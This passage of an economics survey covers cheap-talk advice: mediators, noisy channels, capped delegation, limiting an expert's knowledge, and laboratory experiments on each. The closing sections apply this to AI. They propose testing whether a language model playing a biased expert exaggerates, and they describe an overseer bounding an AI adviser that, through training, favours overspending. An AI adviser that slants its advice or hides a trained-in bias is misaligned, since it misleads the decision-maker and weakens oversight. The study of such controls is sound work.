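Keeping more actions available isn't always better for the decision-maker. At b = 0.2, she could credibly keep three actions, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, with a loss of 0.0433. They have to be this far apart to stop her from revising her choice, and the expert would use the lowest one only 10% of the time. She does better with just 0.29 and 0.71, which give a loss of 0.0392. Kolotilin and colleagues also show that randomising her choice among the remaining actions never helps her.

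### Limiting both knowledge and choice

A decision-maker who can restrict what the expert learns may not want to delegate to him as well. The common example illustrates Ivanov's finding that the two methods can be either substitutes or complements. If the expert has complete freedom, he already uses everything he knows, so limiting his knowledge only makes his choices less accurate. With five equal groups and b = 0.1, the loss would be 0.0133, compared with 0.0100 if he knew the exact state, so in this case she should use only one of the two methods.

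They become complements if she can also restrict his choices. Lou (2021), in *Optimal Delegation with Information Manipulation*, works out the best combination. At b = 0.1, for example, she can let the expert distinguish six equal groups of states and allow only six actions, each 1/60 above the midpoint of its group. Raising the actions slightly makes him willing to report groups that would otherwise be too close together. Her loss is 0.0026, compared with 0.0033 with five groups and no restriction on actions. (Seven slightly unequal groups give 0.0025.)

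The combination helps far more at b = 0.3, where limiting the expert's knowledge does not help by itself. Suppose he learns only whether the state is in the lower or upper half, and the only permitted actions are 0.3 and 0.8. If the state is in the lower half, his ideal action is 0.55, halfway between them, so he is willing to choose 0.3. If it is in the upper half, he chooses 0.8. The decision-maker's loss is 0.0233, less than half the loss under the best binding rule with a fully informed expert.

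She is also no longer tempted to overrule him. If she learned that the state was in the lower half, she would want 0.25, and the closest permitted action is 0.3. Lou shows that this holds for the best combination of limits under fairly general conditions, including those of the uniform-quadratic model. Both sides would choose the same permitted action given what the expert knows, so it doesn't matter who chooses. She still has to enforce the list of permitted actions and keep him from learning more.

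When the bias is large, the expert may prefer to know less. At b = 0.45, a fully informed expert faces a cap of 0.55. If he knows only which half the state is in, the decision-maker can safely offer him a choice between 0.45 and 0.95. His expected loss then falls from 0.243 to 0.083, and hers falls from 0.081 to 0.061. Lou's other examples include judges who decide both which evidence a jury may hear and which charges it may consider.

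### Paying for advice

A decision-maker might find it easier to promise money than to give up control of her decision. In 2008, Krishna and Morgan studied a decision-maker who commits to paying the expert based on his report but remains free to act as she likes.

Complete honesty is expensive. If the decision maker is going to choose exactly the state the expert reports, she has to pay him 2b more for a report of 0 than for a report of 1, with payments falling steadily in between, to cancel what he would gain by exaggerating. At b = 0.1, the average payment is 0.1, in the same units as her loss, while plain talk without payments would leave her with a loss of only 0.0308.

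She can do better by paying only for low reports. Suppose she pays for an exact report of any state below 0.2, with the payment falling from 0.05 at a state of 0 to 0.01 at 0.2. For higher states, the expert reports without payment whether the state is below or above 0.4, and she chooses an action of 0.3 or 0.7. An expert who sees a state of 0.2 can get either 0.3, his ideal action, or an action of 0.2 with a payment of 0.01, which exactly offsets his loss from the lower action. Her payments average 0.006 and her loss from the actions is 0.0187, for a total of 0.0247, which is better than plain talk but almost three times the loss under the cap.

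In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, Geffner (2026) considers payments that depend on the action and on the true state, which somebody verifies afterwards. For example, a technician may earn more by selling a new appliance than by repairing an old one. The customer can promise a tip if a repair succeeds, which gives the technician a reason to recommend a repair when it would work. A seller can similarly offer a refund if a product proves defective.

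The order of the promises matters. If the decision-maker commits first and the expert can then add his own promise, there is always an equilibrium that maximises their combined payoff, but there may also be one that is worse than any equilibrium without payments. If the expert commits first, their combined payoff can't fall below what the best fixed action would give them, though the maximum may be unattainable. If both commit at the same time, every equilibrium may fall short of the maximum, and some may be worse than any equilibrium without payments.

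## Which levers are equivalent and how they rank

The lowest loss a mediator can achieve, b(1 − b)/3, is also a lower bound for noisy channels and for conversations of any length, because a mediator could reproduce the result of either. A noisy channel can reach this bound, and sometimes an ordinary conversation can too. To get below it, the decision-maker has to limit what the expert knows or give up some of her freedom to act.

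### Noise in place of a mediator

The best mediator's rule at b = 0.1 uses three groups of states, because 0.1 lies between 1/18 and 1/8. The formula from Goltsman and colleagues puts the cut-offs at

θ₁ = 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04 and θ₂ = 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32.

The mediator recommends 0.10 for the lowest group and the midpoints, 0.18 and 0.66, for the other two. With probability μ, however, he replaces either of the higher recommendations with 0.10. The decision-maker follows a recommendation of 0.10 only if the average state behind it is 0.10. The lowest group has length 0.04 and average 0.02, and the states above it have length 0.96 and average 0.52, so

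(0.04 × 0.02 + μ × 0.96 × 0.52) / (0.04 + μ × 0.96) = 0.10.

The solution is μ = 1/126. The cut-offs, actions and error rate are the same as in Blume and colleagues' noisy-channel example.

At every bias below 1/2, a noisy channel with the right error rate does as well as the best mediator. Although a mediator could garble each report differently, the best one garbles all reports above the lowest group at the same rate and into the same low recommendation. A channel with a fixed error rate can do the same.

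The expert and the decision-maker also have to use the channel correctly. At b = 0.1 and an error rate of 1/126, they could settle on a two-group code in which nearly all errors look like "high". The decision-maker's loss would then be 0.0316, worse than with plain talk.

Outside the uniform-quadratic model, one error rate for all messages may not be enough. In Corrao and Dai's example, a platform kept a seller honest by garbling "specialist" three quarters of the time and "general" half the time, which raised average sales from 2 units to 2.5. With a single rate, the seller would always send whichever message led to the most sales when it arrived. Every message he used would therefore have to lead to the same sales, and average sales would stay at 2.

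Whitmeyer (2020), in *Bayesian Elicitation*, lets the decision-maker choose any garbling, including one with different error rates for different messages. If talk is free, there are finitely many states, and there are at least as many messages as states, choosing the garbling is as good as having a mediator. The expert can use a separate message for each state, and the garbling can turn that message into each recommendation with the same probability the mediator would have used. With fewer messages, some states have to share one, and the equivalence can fail.

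The uniform-quadratic model has infinitely many states, but the best rule distinguishes only N groups of states. A channel that loses messages therefore needs only N − 1 messages, plus silence. At b = 0.1, two messages are enough.

The equivalence also holds for some other distributions of the state. Goltsman and colleagues report that a rule of the same form is optimal when the distribution has what they call a linear hazard rate. The hazard rate at a state is its probability density divided by the probability of a higher state. They did not publish the proof.

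### Two rounds of talk

Two people can also create useful noise by themselves, without a faulty channel or a third party. Krishna and Morgan showed this in 2004 with a two-round conversation, which works as follows when b = 0.1.

In the first round, both people speak at the same time. The expert says whether the state is below or above 0.2. Each also names a random number from 1 to 9. They add the two numbers, subtract 9 if the total is more than 9, and end the conversation if the result is 4 or less. Economists call this a jointly controlled lottery. Neither person can change the odds alone, as when the two sides sent random numbers to a mediator.

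If the expert said "below", the decision-maker chooses 0.1 whatever the lottery's outcome. If he said "above" and the conversation ends, she chooses 0.6, the average of the states above 0.2. If the conversation continues, he says whether the state is above 0.4, and she chooses 0.7 if he says it is and 0.3 if he says it isn't.

An expert who sees a state of 0.2 wants a decision of 0.3. If he says "below", the decision is 0.1, a squared error of 0.04. If he says "above", it is 0.3 with probability 5/9 and 0.6 with probability 4/9, so his expected squared error is also 0.04. He is indifferent, so the cut-off holds. The decision-maker's loss is 0.0300, the same as with the best mediator.

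The risk of an early end keeps the expert honest. If he were sure the conversation would continue, he could get 0.3 by saying "above", and would do so in every state higher than 0.1. Blume and colleagues point out that this mechanism relies on the expert's dislike of risk, whereas a noisy channel can help even when he doesn't mind risk.

If the lottery ends the conversation after the expert has said "above", both parties would do better on average by continuing. Her expected squared error in those states would fall from 0.0533 to 0.0233, and his would fall by the same amount. The arrangement works only if they treat anything said after that point as babble. If they expected to continue anyway, the threat of ending the conversation would no longer keep him honest.

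Goltsman and colleagues prove that talk with a fixed maximum number of rounds can match the best mediator if the bias is at most 1/8, but not if it is between 1/8 and 1/2. To match the mediator, a conversation must give the expert who sees state 0 exactly the action he wants, b. In face-to-face talk, the decision-maker remembers everything the expert has said, so nobody can secretly turn the expert's report of a high state into a low one. The decision-maker then takes action b only for an unbroken range of states starting at 0. Because b has to equal the average of those states, the range must end at 2b.

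An expert who sees a state just below 2b wants about 3b but gets b, so he misses by 2b. If he claimed a higher state, he could get at most 1/2 + b, the average of all states above 2b. That misses by 1/2 − 2b. He can be honest only if this miss is at least as large as 2b, which requires b ≤ 1/8. A mediator avoids the problem by secretly mixing some high reports with low ones. The range of states that always lead to b can then be much shorter than 2b.

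For biases between 1/8 and about 0.354, Krishna and Morgan found a different two-round conversation that still conveys information. Goltsman and colleagues could not say whether it is the best possible, and in 2009 nobody knew of an informative conversation at any higher bias. They also left open whether a conversation with no fixed limit on its length could match a mediator.

### When a mediator can match a binding rule

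In the uniform-quadratic model, a decision-maker who can bind herself to a decision rule does much better than one with a mediator, but this isn't true of every conflict. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies two countries on the brink of war and finds that a mediator who can only make suggestions prevents war as often as an arbitrator whose decisions are binding.

In a numerical example of their model, two countries dispute a prize worth 1. Each is strong with probability 0.4 and weak otherwise, and only the country itself knows which. War would destroy a fifth of the prize. Two equally matched countries would each expect 0.4 from fighting. If a strong country fought a weak one, the strong one would expect 0.6 and the weak one 0.2.

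An arbitrator who wants to minimize the chance of war asks each country in private whether it is strong. If both are weak, she splits the prize equally. If only one is strong, she gives it 0.575 of the prize. If both claim to be strong, she splits the prize equally with probability 0.375 and otherwise lets them fight, because weak countries would pretend to be strong if the claim carried no risk. Both are strong with probability 0.16, so the probability of war is 0.16 × 0.625, or 10%.

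A strong country that knows its opponent is weak won't accept 0.575, because it expects 0.6 from a war. So when only one country is strong, the mediator offers it 0.6 three quarters of the time and an equal split the rest of the time, which averages 0.575. When a strong country is offered an equal split, its opponent is equally likely to be weak (probability 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15) or strong (0.4 × 0.375 = 0.15). War would give it 0.5 on average, no more than the offer, so it accepts. The probability of war is again 10%.

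This requires secrecy, because a strong country that learned its opponent was weak would reject an equal split. Hörner and colleagues find that when war is very costly or the uncertainty is large, one or two rounds of direct talks lead to war more often than the best mediation does. A weak country is more willing to admit its weakness to a mediator than to its opponent. The mediator must also be able to walk away, even when both countries are strong and would prefer an equal split to war. If the mediator always offered them that split, weak countries would claim to be strong.

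Whitmeyer finds a similar equivalence when the decision-maker has only two actions and cares about the expert's message only for what it reveals. Garbling the messages is then as good as committing to a decision rule. In his example, a chief operations officer decides whether to close a branch, which is viable with probability 2/3. Her payoff is 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. The branch manager knows whether the branch is viable and prefers to buy new equipment only if it is, but he cares more about keeping the branch open.

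If she can see whether he invests, he makes the same choice in both cases, so she learns nothing. She keeps the branch open and gets 2/3 on average. Suppose instead that she only gets a report from a middle manager, who says "fine" if the branch manager invests and otherwise says "bad" half the time and "fine" the other half. The manager of a failing branch is then willing not to invest, since there is an even chance that she will keep the branch open. She closes it when she hears "bad" and gets 5/6 on average. No binding rule would give her more.

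More generally, suppose she would keep the branch open if she had no information. The best binding rule can't be worse for her than always keeping it open, and it differs from that policy only when it tells her to close. Closing must therefore be at least as good for her on average in those cases. Keeping it open must be right on average in the remaining cases, or she would not have favoured it without information. She is therefore willing to follow the rule without having promised to.

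With three actions, the argument can fail. In Whitmeyer's example, the expert wants to avoid one action and is indifferent between the other two. The decision-maker prefers the action he dislikes when the state is low. If she promises not to take it then, he reports honestly and her average payoff is 1.385. Without the promise, she would take that action after a report of a low state, and the best garbling gives her only 1.288.

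The uniform-quadratic model has infinitely many actions, and Jain and Roy calculate that the gap in loss between the best mediator and the best binding rule is b(1 − 2b)²/3. The gap is largest at a bias of 1/6, where the loss is 0.0463 with the mediator and 0.0216 with the binding rule. Under that rule, each action below the cap is chosen in exactly one state, so the decision-maker knows the state and wants to lower the action. Hörner's mediator could hide an opponent's weakness without making peace less likely. Here, a mediator could make the decision-maker accept the higher action only by also recommending it in still higher states, which would make her decision less accurate.

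### The ranking

The table gives the decision-maker's loss when each lever is set optimally for the expert's true bias. The "Noise or mediator" row covers both levers because they are equivalent here. In the last row, the expert learns only which of several intervals contains the state.

| Arrangement | b = 0.05 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.25 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain talk | 0.0159 | 0.0308 | 0.0608 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
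| Noise or mediator | 0.0158 | 0.0300 | 0.0533 | 0.0625 | 0.0700 |
| Expert decides freely | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0400 | 0.0625 | 0.0900 |
| Expert decides up to a cap | 0.0023 | 0.0087 | 0.0293 | 0.0417 | 0.0540 |
| Coarsely informed expert | 0.0008 | 0.0033 | 0.0193 | 0.0208 | 0.0833 |

Limiting the expert's knowledge gives the lowest loss at every bias up to 1/4, and the cap comes second. The differences are very large at small biases. The loss is roughly b/3 with noise or mediation, so halving the bias halves the loss. It is b² with delegation and about b²/3 with a coarsely informed expert, so halving the bias divides the loss by four.

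The ranking changes just above a bias of 1/4, where limiting the expert's knowledge stops working and its loss jumps from 0.0208 to 0.0833. The cap is then the best of these arrangements until the bias reaches 1/2. By coincidence, noise also starts to do better than full delegation above a bias of 1/4, where their losses, b(1 − b)/3 and b² respectively, are equal.

Noise and mediation never help much in this model. Jain and Roy show that when plain talk uses j intervals, its loss exceeds the best mediator's by exactly

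(2j²b − 1)²/(12j²).

The gap between plain talk and the mediator is zero at the biases where noise can't help, such as 1/8 and 1/18, and largest at the biases where the expert is about to lose a message. At those points the loss is b/3 from plain talk and b(1 − b)/3 with the mediator, so the mediator removes a share b of the loss. That is about 8% at a bias of 1/12 and 4% at 1/24. The share is never greater than the bias, and it peaks at 25% when b = 1/4.

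At b = 0.1, the expert loses 0.0027 under the cap and 0.0133 when his knowledge is limited to five groups, so he prefers the cap. The decision-maker would rather limit the expert's knowledge. Both of them prefer either arrangement to plain talk or noise.

The table leaves out groups that combine separate intervals, and combinations of levers such as Lou's. Both can reduce the loss further.

### How the loss grows with the conflict

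The levers also differ in how quickly the loss grows as the bias rises, which Jain and Roy compare for plain talk, mediation and a binding rule. With a mediator, the loss grows fastest when the bias is small. Raising the bias from 0 to 0.05 adds 0.0158 to the loss, while raising it from 0.30 to 0.35 adds only 0.0058. With a binding cap, the same two steps add 0.0023 and 0.0113, because a small bias makes the cap bind only in the highest states. The loss from plain talk equals the mediator's at biases of 1/8, 1/18 and so on, and is slightly higher in between.

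These shapes matter when the bias depends on something that neither side knows yet. In Jain and Roy's main example, a regional manager wants more capacity than headquarters does, especially if demand will be strong. Headquarters can commission a public forecast of demand before asking for the manager's advice. The forecast changes how far the manager's interests are from those of headquarters, but it contains no information about local conditions, which only the manager knows.

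Suppose the bias is 0.05 if demand is weak and 0.15 if it is strong, and the two are equally likely. Without a forecast, the manager behaves as if the bias were 0.1. With a perfect forecast, both sides know which bias applies. The table gives the average loss, assuming that demand doesn't affect what headquarters wants to build.

| Arrangement | No forecast | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Plain talk | 0.0308 | 0.0296 |
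| Mediator | 0.0300 | 0.0292 |
| Cap | 0.0087 | 0.0102 |

The forecast improves advice given through a mediator because the benefit of a smaller conflict outweighs the harm from a larger one. With a cap, the harm outweighs the benefit, so headquarters does better without the forecast. Jain and Roy prove that a perfect forecast is always best with a mediator. With a cap, the best policy is often no forecast. If a forecast does help, it either reveals demand fully or sometimes signals that the conflict is large, so headquarters knows when to take discretion away from the manager.

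With plain talk, a deliberately vague forecast can be best, because the manager's advice gets worse in steps as the bias grows. In one of Jain and Roy's examples, the bias is either 0.0249 or 0.26, with an average of 0.08, and demand also slightly affects headquarters' own decision. A perfect forecast would allow the manager five distinct messages when demand is weak and none when it is strong. The best forecast blurs the two cases, making the expected bias either about 0.027, which allows four messages, or about 0.146, which allows two.

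Headquarters' loss, including the part due to not knowing demand, is 0.0273 with no forecast, 0.0259 with a perfect one and 0.0243 with the vague one. With a cap and no forecast, the loss is only 0.0067. Careful control of public information is therefore a poor substitute for a binding rule, but it may be worth having when headquarters can't enforce one.

### Misjudging the bias

So far, the decision-maker has known the bias exactly. Suppose she sets each lever for a bias of 0.1 and then can't change it. The table shows what happens if the true bias is slightly lower or higher, once she and the expert have adjusted their behaviour to it.

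| Arrangement, set for b = 0.1 | True b = 0.08 | True b = 0.1 | True b = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain talk | 0.0263 | 0.0308 | 0.0352 |
| Noise at 1 in 126 | 0.0245 | 0.0300 | 0.0353 |
| Expert decides freely | 0.0064 | 0.0100 | 0.0144 |
| Cap of 0.9 | 0.0058 | 0.0087 | 0.0121 |
| Five equal groups | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0233 |

At a true bias of 0.12, the ranking of the top two reverses. The coarsely informed expert can no longer report all five groups credibly, and the decision-maker's loss is seven times what she planned for. With exactly equal groups, this happens as soon as the bias passes 0.1, so a true bias of 0.101 would cause as large a loss as 0.12.

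The cap has no such threshold. The expert chooses θ + b whenever that is below the cap, whatever his bias, so a larger bias only shifts his choices up slightly. The best cap for a bias of 0.12 is 0.88, which would also give a loss of 0.0121 to four decimal places.

Noise is not very sensitive to the error either, but it can reduce the loss only slightly at a bias of 0.12, where plain talk is already almost as good as a mediator because 0.12 is close to 1/8. At a bias of 0.08, the same noise level is nearly ideal and reduces the loss by about 7%.

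A decision-maker who limits the expert's knowledge can protect herself by assuming a higher bias than she expects. Overestimating the bias gives her less detail but keeps the expert honest. For example, using four equal groups instead of five gives a loss of 0.0052, well below the cap's loss when the bias is 0.1 or 0.12. The cap of 0.9 does better only if the true bias is below about 0.076.

The safety margin adds a lot to her loss when she knows little about the bias. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be anything from 0.05 to 0.2. She could ensure honest reports by using the three groups with cuts at 0.2 and 0.8, which give a loss of 0.0193 whatever the bias is. A cap of 0.9 would give an average loss of 0.0143, and even letting the expert decide freely would give 0.0175.

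## What experiments with people and language models show

The gains from noise and mediation depend on both sides allowing correctly for garbled messages and expecting the same equilibrium. Economists have used laboratory games played for money to test whether people do this.

### The carrier pigeon with real players

Blume and colleagues turned the carrier-pigeon example into a game for 456 students in Hong Kong. Half played the expert and half the decision-maker, for 60 rounds with randomly changing partners. States A and B were equally likely. The payoffs in points were as follows, with the expert's first and the actions relabelled to match the pigeon example:

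| State | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110, 120 | 60, 100 | 10, 0 |
| B | 80, 0 | 130, 90 | 10, 120 |

With no advice, the decision-maker should choose Y, which gives her 95 on average. In two treatments she saw the expert's message exactly as he sent it. In the other three, a mediator with a fixed rule came between them. He always passed on the message "B", but he changed "A" to "B" half the time. (Some treatments used messages that recommended an action instead of naming a state. This made no difference to how people ended up playing.)

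As in the pigeon example, an expert who sees state B should tell the truth with the mediator but claim "A" when talking directly, which makes the direct messages worthless.

Most experts behaved this way. Under direct talk, experts who saw state B falsely claimed "A" 61% of the time in the first ten rounds and 88% in the last ten. With the mediator, that rate rose only from 21% to 25%.

The effect on payoffs was smaller. The observed figures are averages for the last ten rounds.

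| | Expert, predicted | Expert, observed | Decision-maker, predicted | Decision-maker, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct talk | 95 | 80.9 | 95 | 85.6 |
| With the mediator | 107.5 | 85.8 | 100 | 90.4 |

The mediator raised the decision-makers' average payoff by 4.8 points, close to the predicted 5. But with or without a mediator, they would have earned more by ignoring every message and always choosing Y.

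One reason is that about a fifth of decision-makers seem to have overlooked the mediator. They replied to "B" with Z, which makes sense under direct talk if experts are honest, but no belief about the experts can justify it with the mediator. At least half of the messages sent in state A arrive as "B", so the probability of state B after that message is at most 2/3. Z is then worth at most 80 and Y at least 93.

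Although most experts told the truth, the remaining lies were also enough to eliminate the decision-maker's theoretical gain from mediation. Replying to "A" with X is worthwhile for her only if no more than two in nine experts in state B claim "A". By the last ten rounds a quarter of them did, so a decision-maker who knew the true frequencies would have chosen Y after every message.

These figures come from a 2019 draft. In the version published in 2023, Blume and colleagues report that the mediator's language matters too. Mediation improved communication in several languages that fitted the mediator's rule, but not in one that didn't. In the theory, messages are only labels, and several standard ways of choosing between equilibria predicted a sharply different result for that language. The model that predicted the failure assumes people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and reason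 a few steps about how others will respond.

### More honesty without more peace

Mediation was less successful in an experiment on conflict. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the model of Hörner and colleagues, in which a mediator with no enforcement power can prevent wars. The 144 subjects were mostly students in New York.

Two players divide 100 points, and each knows only whether he is strong or weak. If they can't agree, they fight and only 70 points remain. A strong player then gets all 70 against a weak one, and equally matched players get 35 each. In 20 rounds, the players sent messages to each other and then made demands. In another 20, they sent private messages to a computer that followed the optimal mediation rule. The rule stayed on their screen throughout.

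| Chance of being strong | Weak players who admit it, direct talk | Weak players who admit it, mediator | Peace, direct talk | Peace, mediator | Peace predicted with the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 31% | 57% | 57% | 55% | 87.5% |
| 1/3 | 30% | 64% | 49% | 46% | 78% |

Weak players were about twice as likely to admit their weakness to the mediator as to their opponent, as the theory predicts, but peace was no more frequent with the mediator.

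Casella and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that the same rule has many equilibria, and the prediction refers only to the most peaceful one. That equilibrium is also very fragile when the chance of being strong is 1/2. The mediator's rule in that case is:

- If both players say they are weak, it proposes an equal split.
- If only one claims to be strong, it offers him 70 and the other player 30 with probability 5/8. Otherwise it proposes an equal split.
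- If both claim to be strong, it proposes an equal split half the time and otherwise lets them fight.

A strong player who is offered 50 can't tell whether his opponent is strong or weak. If everyone is honest, the opponent is strong with probability 4/7, so a fight is worth 50 on average. This equals the mediator's offer, so the player is only just willing to accept.

Now suppose one weak player in ten claims to be strong. When a strong player is offered an equal split, the opponent is then slightly more likely to be weak, and a fight is worth 50.3, so the strong player should refuse. Once other strong players refuse, accepting makes a difference only against a weak opponent, who could be beaten for 70. All strong players should therefore refuse, and even if every message were honest, peace would fall from 87.5% to 56%. Casella and colleagues prove that any amount of lying rules out the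 peaceful equilibrium.

In the experiment, strong players who had been honest rejected more than a third of equal splits. That is far less often than the theory predicts once some players lie, perhaps because people dislike risk. Still, these rejections and the lies of weak players together cancelled the benefit of mediation. Only 5 of the 72 subjects who played this version always behaved as the most peaceful equilibrium requires.

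When the chance of being strong is 1/3, the best rule reveals the opponent's strength and the equilibrium isn't fragile in this way. Much of the trouble in this case came from strong players who didn't say they were strong. They then received low offers, which they mostly rejected. They lost nothing by doing this, because a strong player gets 70 from a weak one whether they agree or fight. More generally, Casella and colleagues find that people's mistakes lowered their own payoffs only a little but caused many more conflicts.

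A less ambitious rule might work better. If each player has a 1/2 chance of being strong, the mediator could always offer 70 to a player who alone claims to be strong, and propose an equal split only a fifth of the time when both claim to be. In theory this gives peace 80% of the time instead of 87.5%, but a few lies would lower that figure only gradually. Blume and colleagues left a similar margin in their game. Changing 30% of the "A" messages would have been optimal, but the decision-maker would then have been indifferent between Y and Z after hearing "B", so their mediator changed half.

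The decision-maker in the uniform-quadratic model can choose any action, so mediation should be less fragile there than in the conflict game. If a few experts lie, she adjusts her reply slightly and doesn't have to switch from accepting to fighting.

Casella and colleagues also had the subjects take turns as mediators, without binding them to any rule. A mediator earned most when both players accepted the proposal. Peace was less frequent than under direct talk, at 50% and 40%. A mediator without a fixed rule can't credibly threaten to walk away, though inexperience may also have contributed.

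### Noise that the expert controls

Survey researchers have used noise since 1965, when Stanley Warner proposed a technique called randomised response for sensitive questions, such as whether someone has taken drugs. The respondent rolls a die in private. If it shows 1 to 4, he answers "yes" or "no" to the statement "I have taken drugs". If it shows 5 or 6, he responds to "I have not taken drugs" instead. A "yes" reveals little about him, but a researcher who knows the odds can still estimate how common drug use is.

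A noisy channel garbles the message regardless of what the expert wants. Here the respondent has to garble it himself, and nobody can see whether he follows the die, so the method works only if he has some preference for telling the truth.

In *Eliciting private information with noise* (2019), Blume, Lai and Lim created that preference by paying subjects for truthful answers. The payment was too small to make honesty worthwhile under direct questioning, but large enough once noise was added. Subjects told the truth more often with the noise, but their behaviour fitted equilibria in which some people still lie. A researcher who assumed that everyone was honest would therefore get the wrong estimate.

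Blume, Lai and Lim (2013), in an earlier version of the study, found that randomisation made people more truthful but significantly reduced how much their answers revealed. To see how this can happen, suppose that under direct questioning 40% of drug users admit it and nobody else says "yes", a difference of 40 percentage points between the two groups. With the die, even if everyone were honest, two thirds of users and one third of non-users would say "yes", a difference of only 33 points.

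Noise can make people less forthcoming. In *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) report nine experiments. Respondents worried that an innocent answer would look like an admission. An innocent respondent whose die tells him to say "yes" therefore has a reason to say "no". In several of the experiments, randomized response produced lower or less accurate estimates than direct questions did.

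Chassang and Zehnder (2019), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, compared randomised response with noise that the respondent can't override, in an organisation where informants fear retaliation. In theory, randomised response should be no better than asking directly, since the informant can choose his answer whatever the die shows. A survey that changes some answers itself should do better.

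The survey that changed answers did draw out more information than direct questions. Randomised response also did much better than predicted, but additional experiments suggest this may not last. When players could learn from data on others' behaviour, their play moved towards the equilibrium, in which only noise outside the informant's control helps. Some players also made false accusations, which slightly but persistently distorted the estimated effect of the survey design.

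### Keeping the decision or giving it away

A binding decision rule gives the largest gains when the expert is fully informed, but the decision-maker has to give up some authority. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, studied this choice with 466 subjects in Amsterdam.

A manager and a better-informed worker face three possible projects, A, B and C. In three equally likely states they agree on which project is best, and it gives each of them 80 or 100 points. In a fourth state they disagree. Project A would then give the manager 120 points and the worker 10, C would give the manager 10 and the worker 120, and B would give both 80. The probability that their interests agree is 75%, 60% or 40%, depending on the session.

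The manager could decide after hearing the worker's message, or let the worker decide. Before delegating, she could remove some projects from the list. Removing C works like the cap in the uniform-quadratic model.

Managers used these limits much as the theory predicts. When they had to delegate, they allowed the worker an average of 2.6 projects when interests agreed 75% of the time, 1.9 at 60% and 1.7 at 40%. But when they had the choice, most of them kept the decision:

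| Chance that interests agree | Kept the decision | Delegated with limits | Delegated without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 63% | 8% | 29% |
| 60% | 65% | 31% | 3% |
| 40% | 71% | 29% | 1% |

(Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

This need not have been a mistake, though it looks like reluctance to give up power. When interests agree 75% of the time, full delegation is worth 72.5 points to the manager. Plain talk is worth 67.5 points in the best equilibrium without randomisation and 74.1 in an equilibrium where both sides randomise, so the better choice depends on how people talk.

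Workers were usually honest when their interests agreed with their managers'. When interests conflicted, workers openly said so or withheld information in at most 12% of cases. This was enough to make communication at least as good as delegation for managers. They gained more from communication when interests agreed 60% of the time, and the difference was not significant at 75% or 40%.

At 40%, however, managers would have earned more by always choosing A than they did with either arrangement. The decision-makers in the mediation game also lost by paying attention to advice they should have ignored.

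In some later rounds, managers could not set limits when they delegated. They kept the decision 85% of the time when the rate of agreement between interests was 60%, and 94% of the time when it was 40%. They were right to keep it, because in both cases a manager who always chose A would do better than one who delegated fully.

Lai and Lim (2012), in *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, compared two games in which delegation was all or nothing. In one, delegation was worse for the decision-maker than talking, even if the talk conveyed nothing. Decision-makers almost always kept their authority, and experts told the truth. In the other, delegation was better for the decision-maker than the only equilibrium of plain talk, in which messages convey nothing. Most decision-makers delegated, but a noticeable minority kept their authority.

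Lai and Lim attribute this to a belief that the expert was not fully strategic and so would reveal something useful. The belief was consistent with how experts behaved. If this belief explains the reluctance to delegate, the reluctance should fade where experts get better at exploiting plain talk, as they did over 60 rounds in Hong Kong.

People may also like to decide for themselves. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof cite work by Bartling, Fehr and Herz and by Owens, Grossman and Fackler that measures how much people value control beyond the money it brings. In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's own experiment, managers' answers to questions about control and power didn't predict who delegated, but managers who had earned relatively more from delegation in earlier rounds chose it more often later.

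A manager can lose more by keeping authority if the worker still has to acquire his information. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening studied a game in which the worker must make an effort to become informed. If the manager keeps the decision, the worker has less reason to make that effort, so she may have less to learn from him.

In all these delegation experiments, decision-makers could not take back a decision they had delegated. The experiments therefore test whether people will choose to commit, but not whether they would keep a promise they could break. Even experts who can commit may not make full use of that power. Blume and colleagues describe an experiment by Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) in which experts could commit in advance to a way of reporting. Stronger commitment led to more information when messages couldn't be verified, but some experts behaved as if they could not commit.

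### What this means for language models

A language model gives advice in ordinary text, while most experts in laboratory experiments choose from a short list of messages, which might itself encourage exaggeration. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* tested this by letting experts write freely. They still exaggerated and still revealed more than the equilibrium predicts. Written messages also made the outcomes more efficient, and experts gained more than decision-makers did.

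The experiments on mediation, noise and delegation described above all had human players, so they don't show whether language models would respond the same way. People's honesty when talking directly and their confusion about the mediator both seem to have affected the results. A model might share only one of these tendencies.

A simple test would be to have a language model play the expert in state B of the Hong Kong game, with and without the mediator. Human experts claimed "A" 88% of the time without the mediator and 25% of the time with one. The mediator would be useful only if it made an otherwise dishonest model honest. If the model told the truth in both cases, the mediator would only destroy information, and if the model claimed "A" in both, the mediator would achieve nothing. The decision-maker's role would need a separate test, because the people who played it often misread garbled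 messages even when the experts were honest.

In a test of this kind, the model would read a payoff table in its instructions and play the part of a biased expert. Its answers may not show how it would behave if training had given it a bias. The experimenter might not know about such a bias and could not set it to a chosen value.

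## Whether an overseer can limit what an AI adviser knows or only what it says

Suppose a city council receives a £1 million request to renovate a school and asks an AI system how much to approve. The system reads the surveyor's report, the builders' quotes and the records of earlier projects, and the finance director decides. She is the overseer and decision-maker, and the system is the expert.

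The state θ is the share of the request that the work really needs, so θ = 0.5 means £500,000. The message is the system's report. A bias of 0.1 means the system favours spending £100,000 more than the work needs, perhaps because its developers trained it on ratings from officials who liked generous recommendations. The square root of the loss gives the director's typical error in pounds. At this bias it is about £176,000 with plain talk, £93,000 with a cap and £58,000 if the system can tell apart only five groups of states, which requires her to control what the system knows.

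### How well the model fits

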